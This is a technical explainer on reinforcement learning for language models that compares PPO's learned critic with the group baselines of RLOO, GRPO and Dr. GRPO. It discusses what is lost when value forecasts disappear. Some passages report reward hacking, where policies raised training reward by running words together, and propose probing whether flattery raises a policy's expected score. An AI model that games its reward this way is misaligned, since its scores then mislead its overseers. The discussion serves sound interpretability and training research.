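# Critic-free reinforcement learning for language models and the loss of a value readout

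## What are a critic, a baseline and a value readout?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that score well more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that can already write fluent text. The model answers a prompt, a checking program or a second network gives the answer a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. ChatGPT and many later systems relied on a version of one such algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network, the critic, which predicts, at every point in an answer, what the final score will be.

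Most reasoning models have since been trained without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. This saves memory, and developers no longer have to train a critic, which is hard to do well. But they also lose the critic's running forecast of success, which some researchers would like to use to find out what a model is pursuing. How much information they lose depends on what the critic was forecasting.

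### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, also called the prefix. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives each possible next token its probability, which is the language model itself. An episode ends when the model emits its end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, and the reward arrives only then. Appending a token is deterministic, so once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness in an episode comes from the policy's sampling.

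The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Work on language models usually sets $\gamma = 1$ because the goal is to improve the whole answer, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final score $R$ as the only reward, the return is $R$ at every token.

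Value is the expected return if the current policy carries on from a given state. A companion quantity, $Q$, fixes the next token first, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

With a checker that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, value is simply the probability that the policy will end up right from here. The value of the prompt alone is its success rate on that prompt. And because the next state follows with certainty from the chosen token, the advantage reduces to

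$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

Before the final reward arrives, then, a token's advantage is just the amount by which it moves the value.

A coarser description of the same process treats the whole answer as one action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls its set-up a "bandit environment" in this sense, because each episode has one prompt, one response and one reward. The prompt is then the only state with a value. A critic that outputs a value at every token fits the finer description, in which each token is an action.

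### Why the update subtracts a baseline

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move them:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points in the direction that makes the sampled token more likely, and the return scales the step. The algorithm can't compute the expectation exactly, so it averages over a batch of sampled answers, which gives a noisy estimate. If every reward is positive, every sampled token is pushed towards higher probability, including mediocre ones, and the right direction emerges only after many of these pushes partly cancel.

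A toy example shows how much noise a baseline can remove. A logistic policy with one parameter chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and the reward is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a single sample gives an update of either +0.45 or −0.40. The average update is 0.025, and the standard deviation is 17 times as large. If we subtract a baseline of 0.85, the average reward, from both rewards, the update is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for A and −0.05 × −0.5 = 0.025 for B. The average is unchanged, and the noise is gone because both samples give the same update.

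The subtracted number is the baseline. It can be any number $b(s)$ that does not depend on which token the policy goes on to sample, and the proof that it leaves the expected gradient alone takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

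The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This argument requires taking $b(s)$ outside the sum. A baseline that changed with the sampled token would have to stay inside, and it would generally bias the update.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on all earlier states and actions. They also note that weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. That makes $V^\pi(s_t)$ the natural baseline, but it is unknown. A training method can estimate it by averaging the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, or by training a critic, which takes more compute.

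### The four networks of PPO

InstructGPT-style reinforcement learning from human feedback has three stages. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that hired labelers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. This network takes a prompt and a finished response and returns one number. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the policy on about 31,000 prompts to score well with the reward model.

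That last stage keeps four models in memory, as Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, lists them. The policy and the critic change during training. The reward model stays frozen, and so does the reference model, a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The reference model is there because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that drifts far enough will find text the reward model overrates. Each token therefore costs the policy a small penalty, proportional to how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference:

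$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability under the policy, $q_t$ its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the last token the reward model's score comes on top. One consequence is easy to miss. A critic trained in this set-up forecasts the score minus the penalties still to come, so its output is not quite a forecast of the score alone.

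PPO's own contribution is a limit on the size of each update. Generating answers is costly, so the algorithm takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and meanwhile the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's new probability to its old one, and maximize

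$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier, the objective goes flat and offers nothing for pushing further. The same holds in the other direction for a token with negative advantage. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping or any penalty averaged −0.39. GRPO keeps the clipping. What it discards is the network behind $\hat{A}_t$.

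### How developers build and train a critic

Inside a language model, each position in the text has a hidden state, a long list of numbers computed from that token and everything before it. Normally a final layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A critic has a much smaller layer in its place, the value head, which converts the hidden state into a single number:

$$V_\phi(s_t) = w \cdot h_t + c$$

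Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $w$ and $c$ are learned along with the rest of the critic's parameters $\phi$. The hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over a finished answer gives a forecast for every prefix.

A reward model is built in nearly the same way as a critic. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the two as sharing an architecture, but the critic's output layer works at any token of the response, while the reward model's score is used only at the end. Developers therefore start the critic from a copy of either the reward model or the supervised model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that in preliminary experiments, starting from the reward model was much better for raising the training reward. InstructGPT's critic also started from a reward model. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters, even for its 175-billion-parameter policy,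 because it found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a critic.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) shows a reward model's output at each token of one short summary. The output starts at −4.87, dips to −7.04, and reaches 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Only the last number is meaningful, because training corrected the output only at that token. A critic copied from this model therefore starts with meaningless value estimates at every earlier token.

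Training then pulls them towards the returns. After each batch the algorithm compares the forecast at every token with what actually followed and reduces the squared error:

$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

The critic is trained on individual outcomes rather than expected returns. But the prediction that minimizes average squared error is the mean outcome, so a critic with enough data and capacity converges on the expected return, which is the value. Every policy update changes this value because it changes what usually follows a given prefix. Huang and colleagues describe the trained critic as, in effect, a reward model for each token.

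### Generalized advantage estimation

With a critic in hand there are two obvious ways to estimate a token's advantage. One takes the actual return and subtracts the forecast, $G_t - V(s_t)$. This is right on average however bad the critic is, but it charges each token with the luck of all the sampling that came after it. The other looks one step ahead:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

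This has little noise, and if the critic is wrong, so is the estimate. Using the critic's own later forecasts in place of observed rewards goes by the name of bootstrapping. Generalized advantage estimation blends the two with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum contains only the one-step term when $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel in pairs, leaving $G_t - V(s_t)$.

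An example with made-up values shows the difference. The prompt is "What is 17 × 6?", the policy answers "60 + 42 = 102", and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the final number is right. The example omits the reference penalty and assumes a perfect critic. The policy gets this prompt right 57% of the time. Most of its errors come from 7 × 6, where it writes 42 two times in three and otherwise writes a wrong number and never recovers.

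| Token | Value before | Value after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| + | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 42 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 102 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| end of text | 1.00 | (reward 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The value rises by 0.30 at "42", where the policy could have made a mistake but didn't. If it had written "48", the value would have dropped from 0.60 to 0, giving that token an advantage of −0.60. Later tokens would have had advantages of zero because the value would have stayed at 0. The policy writes "42" two thirds of the time and "48" one third of the time, so the expected advantage at this step is $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.30) - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.60) = 0$. With $\lambda = 0$, the plus sign correctly gets no credit. With $\lambda = 1$,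 it gets 0.40 in this sample and −0.60 in samples where "48" follows, and only an average over many answers shows that it made no difference.

Now suppose the critic is inaccurate, and its forecast stays at 0.60 after "42" and rises only when "102" appears. With $\lambda = 0$, the decisive token "42" gets no credit and "102" gets 0.40. With $\lambda = 1$, "42" still gets 0.40. As Schulman and colleagues explain, a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate.

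A common setting for language models is 0.95, which Huang and colleagues used for summaries of at most 53 tokens. At that length, the critic's prediction error at the last token still counts toward the first token's update with about 7% of its full weight. Over 1,000 tokens the weight falls below one part in $10^{22}$, and the outcome affects the early tokens' updates only through the critic's predictions in between. Training therefore depends on the critic much more for long answers than for short ones, which matters a good deal if critics turn out to be poor on long reasoning.

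### Reward, value, estimate and goal

The reward is a score for a finished answer. The checker or reward model assigns it, and it does not depend on which policy wrote the answer. Value depends on both a prefix and the policy that will continue it. The prefix "60 +" has a value of 0.60 for the policy above and nearly 1 for one that knows its seven times table. A prefix that contains a mistake can still have a high value if the policy usually notices and corrects such mistakes. The scale of the values depends on the scale of the reward. Comparisons between answers determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so OpenAI shifted the scores to give the labelers' demonstrations an average of zero. A critic's output of 2.0 in that setting is not a probability.

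The critic is a separate network that estimates the value, and its estimate can be wrong. PPO uses this estimate to compute updates, but the policy does not need it to generate text.

A policy's goal is whatever its behavior is organized to bring about, which may differ from the reward that trained it. Suppose two policies are trained on arithmetic, and one aims to find the right product while the other aims to print whatever the checker accepts. As long as the checker makes no errors, both can earn the same rewards, and perfect critics for them can give the same forecasts. When the scorer does make errors, value still measures the expected score. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policies earned a higher training reward by running words together without spaces, but a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less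 than 20% of the time. An accurate critic for such a policy would predict a high reward throughout the garbled text.

A value readout is any procedure that yields an inspectable value estimate for a state. A critic is one way to get such an estimate, but it can also be done without one. For example, one can stop the policy after "60 + 42", sample 100 continuations and calculate the fraction that end correctly. If the true value is 0.90, this Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of 0.03, but each additional prefix requires another 100 continuations. A probe, which is a small predictor fitted to the policy's hidden states, takes much less compute to run, but it works only if those states contain information about value.

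Any of these can help researchers study what a model pursues. The reward scores the finished answer, while a running forecast shows at which token the expected score changed. Researchers can also experiment by inserting a flattering sentence into a half-finished answer, or swapping a true figure for a false one, and checking whether the forecast changes. If it rises sharply after the flattery but stays the same after the false figure, and sampling confirms that the forecast is accurate, then flattery raises this policy's expected score and the error does not lower it. That is evidence about what training has been reinforcing, and it suggests what the policy may have come to pursue.

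## How does the average reward of a group of answers replace the critic?

The training program samples several answers to one prompt from the policy, scores each answer, and compares each score with a group baseline, which is an average of the group's scores. RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO all work this way, but they differ in which answers they include in the average and how they rescale the result. To compare them, suppose the policy writes eight answers to a math problem, and the checker gives three a reward of 1 and five a reward of 0.

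### RLOO uses the average of the other answers

REINFORCE is the original policy-gradient algorithm, which needs neither a critic nor clipping. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, adds a baseline to it. With $G$ answers in the group, answer $i$ gets the baseline $b_i$ and the advantage $A_i$:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i$$

For each correct answer in the example, two of the other seven answers are correct, so its baseline is 2/7 and its advantage is 5/7, about +0.71. For each wrong answer, three of the other seven are correct, so its baseline is 3/7 and its advantage is −3/7, about −0.43.

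Leaving an answer's own reward out of the average keeps the update unbiased, because the policy samples the other seven answers independently of it. *Back to Basics* (2024) brought this method to training from human feedback and credits it to Kool and colleagues (2019). The paper compares the baseline to a value function that has no parameters and is estimated again at every training step.

### GRPO also divides by the standard deviation

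GRPO takes the mean of the whole group, including the answer it is scoring, and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j-\mu)^2}$$

The mean reward $\mu$ in the example is 3/8 = 0.375. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which here is 0.484. Each correct answer therefore gets 0.625/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484, or about −0.77.

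These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO averages first over the tokens of each answer and then over the group:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t L_{i,t}\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $L_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of that answer, with $A_i$ as the advantage. $A_i$ has no index $t$ because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. As Lambert notes, standard GRPO applies this penalty in the objective, whereas RLOO usually includes it in the reward. The GRPO mean therefore averages only the scores, while an InstructGPT-style critic's forecast also includes the penalties. Many reasoning runs now omit the penalty.

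### Dr. GRPO removes both divisions

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to dividing by $\sigma$ and by $|y_i|$ in this formula. Its corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses the centered reward $R_i - \mu$ as the advantage, which in the example is +0.625 for a correct answer and −0.375 for a wrong one.

| Method | Baseline, correct answer | Advantage, correct answer | Baseline, wrong answer | Advantage, wrong answer |
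|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2/7 | +0.71 | 3/7 | −0.43 |
| Dr. GRPO | 3/8 | +0.625 | 3/8 | −0.375 |
| GRPO | 3/8 | +1.29 | 3/8 | −0.77 |

The Dr. GRPO advantages are exactly 7/8 of the RLOO ones. This holds for any group and any rewards, because the rewards add up to $R_i + (G-1)b_i$:

$$R_i - \mu = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

The group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, so it is a biased baseline. The bias only shrinks the expected gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its true size, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, without changing its direction. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this.

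Dividing by length discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. If one wrong answer in the example has 200 tokens and another has 2,000, each token carries a weight of −0.0039 in the short answer and −0.00039 in the long one. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this may explain some of the steady growth in answer length that DeepSeek saw while training R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. It also found the same division in several public PPO implementations, so the flaw doesn't come from dropping the critic. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, typically the maximum answer length. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Dr. GRPO also leaves out the reference penalty.

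### The group mean as an estimate of prompt value

The group mean is the average reward of a sample of the current policy's answers, which makes it a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value. With right-or-wrong rewards and a true success rate $p$, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G}}$$

For $p = 0.375$ and eight answers, the standard error is about 0.17, so the measurement is rough. A policy that solves the problem 20% of the time gets exactly three of eight answers right about 15% of the time, and a policy that solves it 60% of the time gets the same result about 12% of the time. With 64 answers, the number in DeepSeek's original implementation, the standard error falls to 0.06.

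It may seem odd that training works with such a noisy baseline. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain why by rewriting the update as a comparison of pairs. They analyze the version without the standard deviation and with the leave-one-out mean. Write $u_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, the direction that makes that answer more likely. The update for one prompt is then

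$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u_i - u_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

Eight answers form 28 pairs. In 13 of them, both answers have the same reward, so these pairs contribute nothing. Each of the other 15 pairs contains one correct and one wrong answer, and pushes the policy towards the correct one. Statisticians call this kind of average over all pairs a U-statistic, and they have had a theory of its error since 1948.

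Zhou and colleagues use that theory to compare the group method with an "oracle" algorithm that subtracts the true prompt value. For a single prompt, the group method's squared error equals the oracle's, which shrinks as $1/G$, plus a remainder that shrinks as $1/G^2$, so noise in the baseline soon becomes negligible as groups grow. They also prove that, under an assumption about how the gradients and rewards relate, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better in the limit. A PPO critic's estimate changes from token to token, so this result does not cover how a large group compares with an accurate critic.

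### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean is 0 and every centered reward is 0. If all eight are right, the mean is 1 and the result is the same. No pair differs in reward, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent and give their probability as

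$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that a group gives no update is about 2% at $p = 0.375$ and $G = 8$, but 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick estimated how often this would happen on real problems using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with the results of 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the prompts would give no update. With groups of 64, 17% still would, partly because the model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded every time on 7.2%.

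When all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong, RLOO gives each an advantage of 0, whereas a critic can still provide a training signal. If the critic put the prompt's value at 0.05, each wrong answer would get an advantage of about −0.05 at the start. RLOO compensates in groups that contain a right answer. When only one answer in eight is right, its baseline is 0 and its advantage is 1, slightly more than the 0.95 it would get with the true value as baseline. The average update is therefore still correct, but RLOO wastes the compute spent on groups where every answer is wrong.

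However, the policy can take a long time to produce its first correct answer to a prompt it almost never solves. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), ordinary GRPO quickly learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones. The paper's remedy is to show the policy part of a reference solution until it succeeds. DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards the uniform groups and samples more prompts until it has enough mixed ones. This keeps every group in the batch useful but requires more sampling, 3.5 times as much in a small simulation by Bay and Yearick.

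### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The division looks like a harmless rescaling, but it changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick show this by collecting the terms of a single prompt's update. If $\bar u_+$ is the average of $u_i$ over the correct answers and $\bar u_-$ the average over the wrong ones, then

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-), \qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-)$$

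The direction is the same under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but the multiplier differs. A group with one correct answer in eight has a $\sigma$ of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split group. The multiplier for the lopsided group is 66% of that for the even group under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

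We can also see this as a change of objective. Without the division, and with large groups, the expected update for a prompt is $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises its success rate fastest. Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ turns this into

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, and Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$ itself. Under GRPO, an extra percentage point of success counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt with $p = 0.05$ as on one with $p = 0.5$, whereas Dr. GRPO weights both equally.

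The effect is weaker at realistic group sizes because extreme prompts most often produce uniform groups. At $p = 0.05$, a group of eight produces on average 54% of the GRPO update that an unlimited group would. Reaching 95% takes 69 answers, compared with 11 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that, with very large groups on Big-Math, the division would raise the share of the gradient going to extreme prompts (success rates below 10% or above 90%) from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the share was 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

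*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias, which is correct if the goal is to maximize the average success rate. Lambert points out that removing it also has a downside, since a hard prompt with a single correct answer may be the one worth learning from. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not affect another. In a language model, all prompts share the same parameters, so the size of the benefit could be quite different.

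### How many answers per prompt?

Generating answers is the main expense, so a developer with a budget of $N$ answers per update has to choose between many prompts with few answers each and few prompts with many. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, split the variance of the update into two parts to find the better choice:

$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{G}{N}\,\Sigma_b$$

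$\Sigma_w$ measures how much the gradient varies among answers to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ measures how much the average gradient varies between prompts. With $N$ fixed, the first term does not depend on the group size $G$, while the second grows in proportion to it. Sampling more answers to one geometry problem, for example, cannot average out the variation due to the problem itself. By this formula, the best choice is one answer per prompt.

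Choi and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They kept the total number of answers fixed and measured the variance of the gradient at several points in training, with either one or eight answers per prompt. Eight answers per prompt gave higher variance every time, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all math.

The result depends on where the baseline comes from. In both conditions, Choi and colleagues took the baselines from eight further answers per prompt, which they had generated beforehand and did not count in the budget. This isolates the effect of prompt variety, but GRPO has no such extra answers. With one answer per prompt, the group mean equals the answer's own reward, so every advantage is zero. The finding supports getting the baseline from outside the group, as Choi and colleagues do in their own training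 method with a small probe on the policy's hidden states.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, include the noise of the group average itself. For the leave-one-out version, they get an expected squared error of

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{c_1 G}{N} + \frac{c_2}{N} + \frac{c_3}{N(G-1)}$$

The first two terms correspond to those of Choi and colleagues: $c_1$ measures differences between prompts and $c_2$ differences between answers to one prompt. The third is the price of estimating the baseline from the group, and it falls as the group grows. Setting the derivative with respect to $G$ to zero gives the best group size:

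$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

For instance, the best size is 8 if $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, and 4 if it is 9 times $c_1$. The two analyses are therefore compatible. Larger groups improve the baseline but reduce variety, so there is no reason to use them if the baseline is available without them.

The best group size can differ between tasks and change during training. Gong and colleagues found this by measuring the error at four checkpoints on each of four tasks, including grade-school math and prime factorization. Zhou and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had earlier derived a best group size that does not depend on the length or budget of training. The procedure Gong and colleagues built draws a pilot sample about every 50 steps, estimates $c_3/c_1$, and resets the group size. Because the estimate becomes unstable when $c_1$ is small, the procedure penalizes group sizes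 whose estimated error is uncertain. Models trained this way did better than models trained with fixed group sizes, and training took only modestly longer.

### Predicting prompt value without sampling a group

Even the best uniform group size wastes answers. As *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates, eight attempts may be too few to get one correct answer to a hard question and more than an easy question needs. Knowing each prompt's success rate in advance could allow a better allocation of answers across prompts, but the group mean is only available after the answers have been generated.

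Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V_0*, predict the success rate beforehand. Their model, $V_0$, is named after "state zero", the prompt before any answer token. Given a new prompt and a record of the policy's past results on other prompts, each marked 1 for solved or 0 for failed, it estimates the probability that the policy will solve the new prompt. When the policy improves, $V_0$ needs only a fresh record and does not have to be retrained.

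To make the prediction, a frozen embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters first converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. A trained adapter then condenses each vector into a short row of features. The rows and their labels (0 or 1) form the input table for TabPFN, a network pretrained to fill in a missing label from the labeled rows in the same table.

Such a model can learn to ignore the prompt. A record full of 1s comes from a strong policy, so predicting success on any prompt will usually be right. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a loss that compares two prompts under the same record, one solved and one failed, and rewards the model for ranking the solved one higher. The policy's overall strength is the same for both prompts, so it cancels out of the comparison.

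They tested $V_0$ during GRPO training of three policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and compared it with a conventional value model that they kept training alongside the policy. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the predictions rank solved prompts above failed ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Policy | $V_0$, first epoch | Conventional, first epoch | $V_0$, all epochs | Conventional, all epochs |
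|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.887 | 0.708 | 0.913 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.883 | 0.637 | 0.879 | 0.830 |

Most of the advantage comes in the first epoch (the first pass through the training prompts), when the conventional model has seen little data. Over all epochs the gap narrows, and it almost disappears for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

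$V_0$ shows that prompt value is fairly predictable from a policy's track record, without access to the policy's internals. These predictions can reveal little about a policy's goals, because two policies with different goals would get identical predictions if their records matched.

### What kind of readout the group mean is

The group mean gives one number per prompt. In the earlier example of 17 × 6, a very large group would recover the prompt's value of 0.57, but not the rise in value at the token "42" or the value at any other later token. With 0.57 as the baseline, every token of "60 + 42 = 102" gets the same centered advantage of 0.43, including the plus sign and the end-of-text token.

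The same thing happens across whole conversations. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions in a dialogue, and treats each conversation as one answer. If a conversation contains one useful question and one redundant one, both get the same advantage. GRPO can distinguish between steps if a separate model scores each of them, but then the information about steps comes from that model, not the group.

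The policy still learns which steps help. A useful step appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so its probability rises over many groups. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a model to find inputs that produce a given output from a string function, rewarding only the final solutions. On problems like those in training, the model worked backward from the function's structure in 85% of cases rather than guessing whole inputs. They explain this with a theoretical analysis in which training on outcomes alone favors steps that rule out many candidates at once, because those steps raise the chance of success more. The policy's parameters come to reflect these differences between steps, but the training program never computes a value for any step.

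The group's mean reward also depends on the policy that produced the answers. An update may change the success rate, and the old mean then describes the earlier policy. Zhang and colleagues included such outdated results in their comparison, using a prompt's outcome in the previous epoch to predict its outcome in the current one. The AUC was between 0.73 and 0.86, so old results still indicated which prompts were easier, but as probabilities they were much less accurate than $V_0$'s predictions.

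GRPO's advantages preserve even less information about the expected reward than the group means do. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group whose reward-model scores differ by hundredths can have the same advantages as one whose scores differ by whole points. A researcher needs the raw scores to recover the expected reward.

The training program calculates the group mean, uses it for one batch and then discards it. No network stores the mean, so it is lost unless the developers log the scores. A researcher who has the finished policy can estimate a prompt's value again by sampling new answers. Estimating values within an answer requires sampling continuations from each prefix, which RLOO and GRPO in their standard forms never do.

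## Why did reasoning-model training give up the critic?

OpenAI used PPO in its earlier work on summaries and again for InstructGPT in 2022, and PPO with a critic became the standard way to train on human feedback. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods divide credit among the parts of an answer, puts the length of answers in that period at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without a critic, and the model averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, an American math contest.

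Developers dropped the critic because it takes up memory and engineering time, its estimates seemed poor, and automatic checkers made it easy to score many answers instead.

### The case that a pretrained policy needs less variance reduction

*Back to Basics*, a February 2024 paper from Cohere, argued that PPO addresses a problem language models hardly have. Reinforcement learning traditionally starts from a random policy, whose gradient estimates are very noisy. Bootstrapping from a critic reduces the noise but adds some bias, which is worth accepting in that setting. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Its updates are less likely to be destructively noisy, so the paper concluded that there was little reason to accept the bias.

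In a test of PPO on a dialogue task with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, reward rose with λ and was highest at λ = 1, which involves no bootstrapping. Clipping also mattered little, since it took effect less than 5% of the time and removing it did no harm.

They then compared whole algorithms on summaries and dialogue, using GPT-4 to judge each policy's answers against those in the datasets. "Vanilla policy gradient" in the table uses a learned critic as a baseline but never bootstraps from it. The REINFORCE version subtracts the average of all rewards so far in training, so every prompt shares the same baseline.

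| Method | Learned critic | Win rate, summaries | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | yes, as baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average | no | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | no | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

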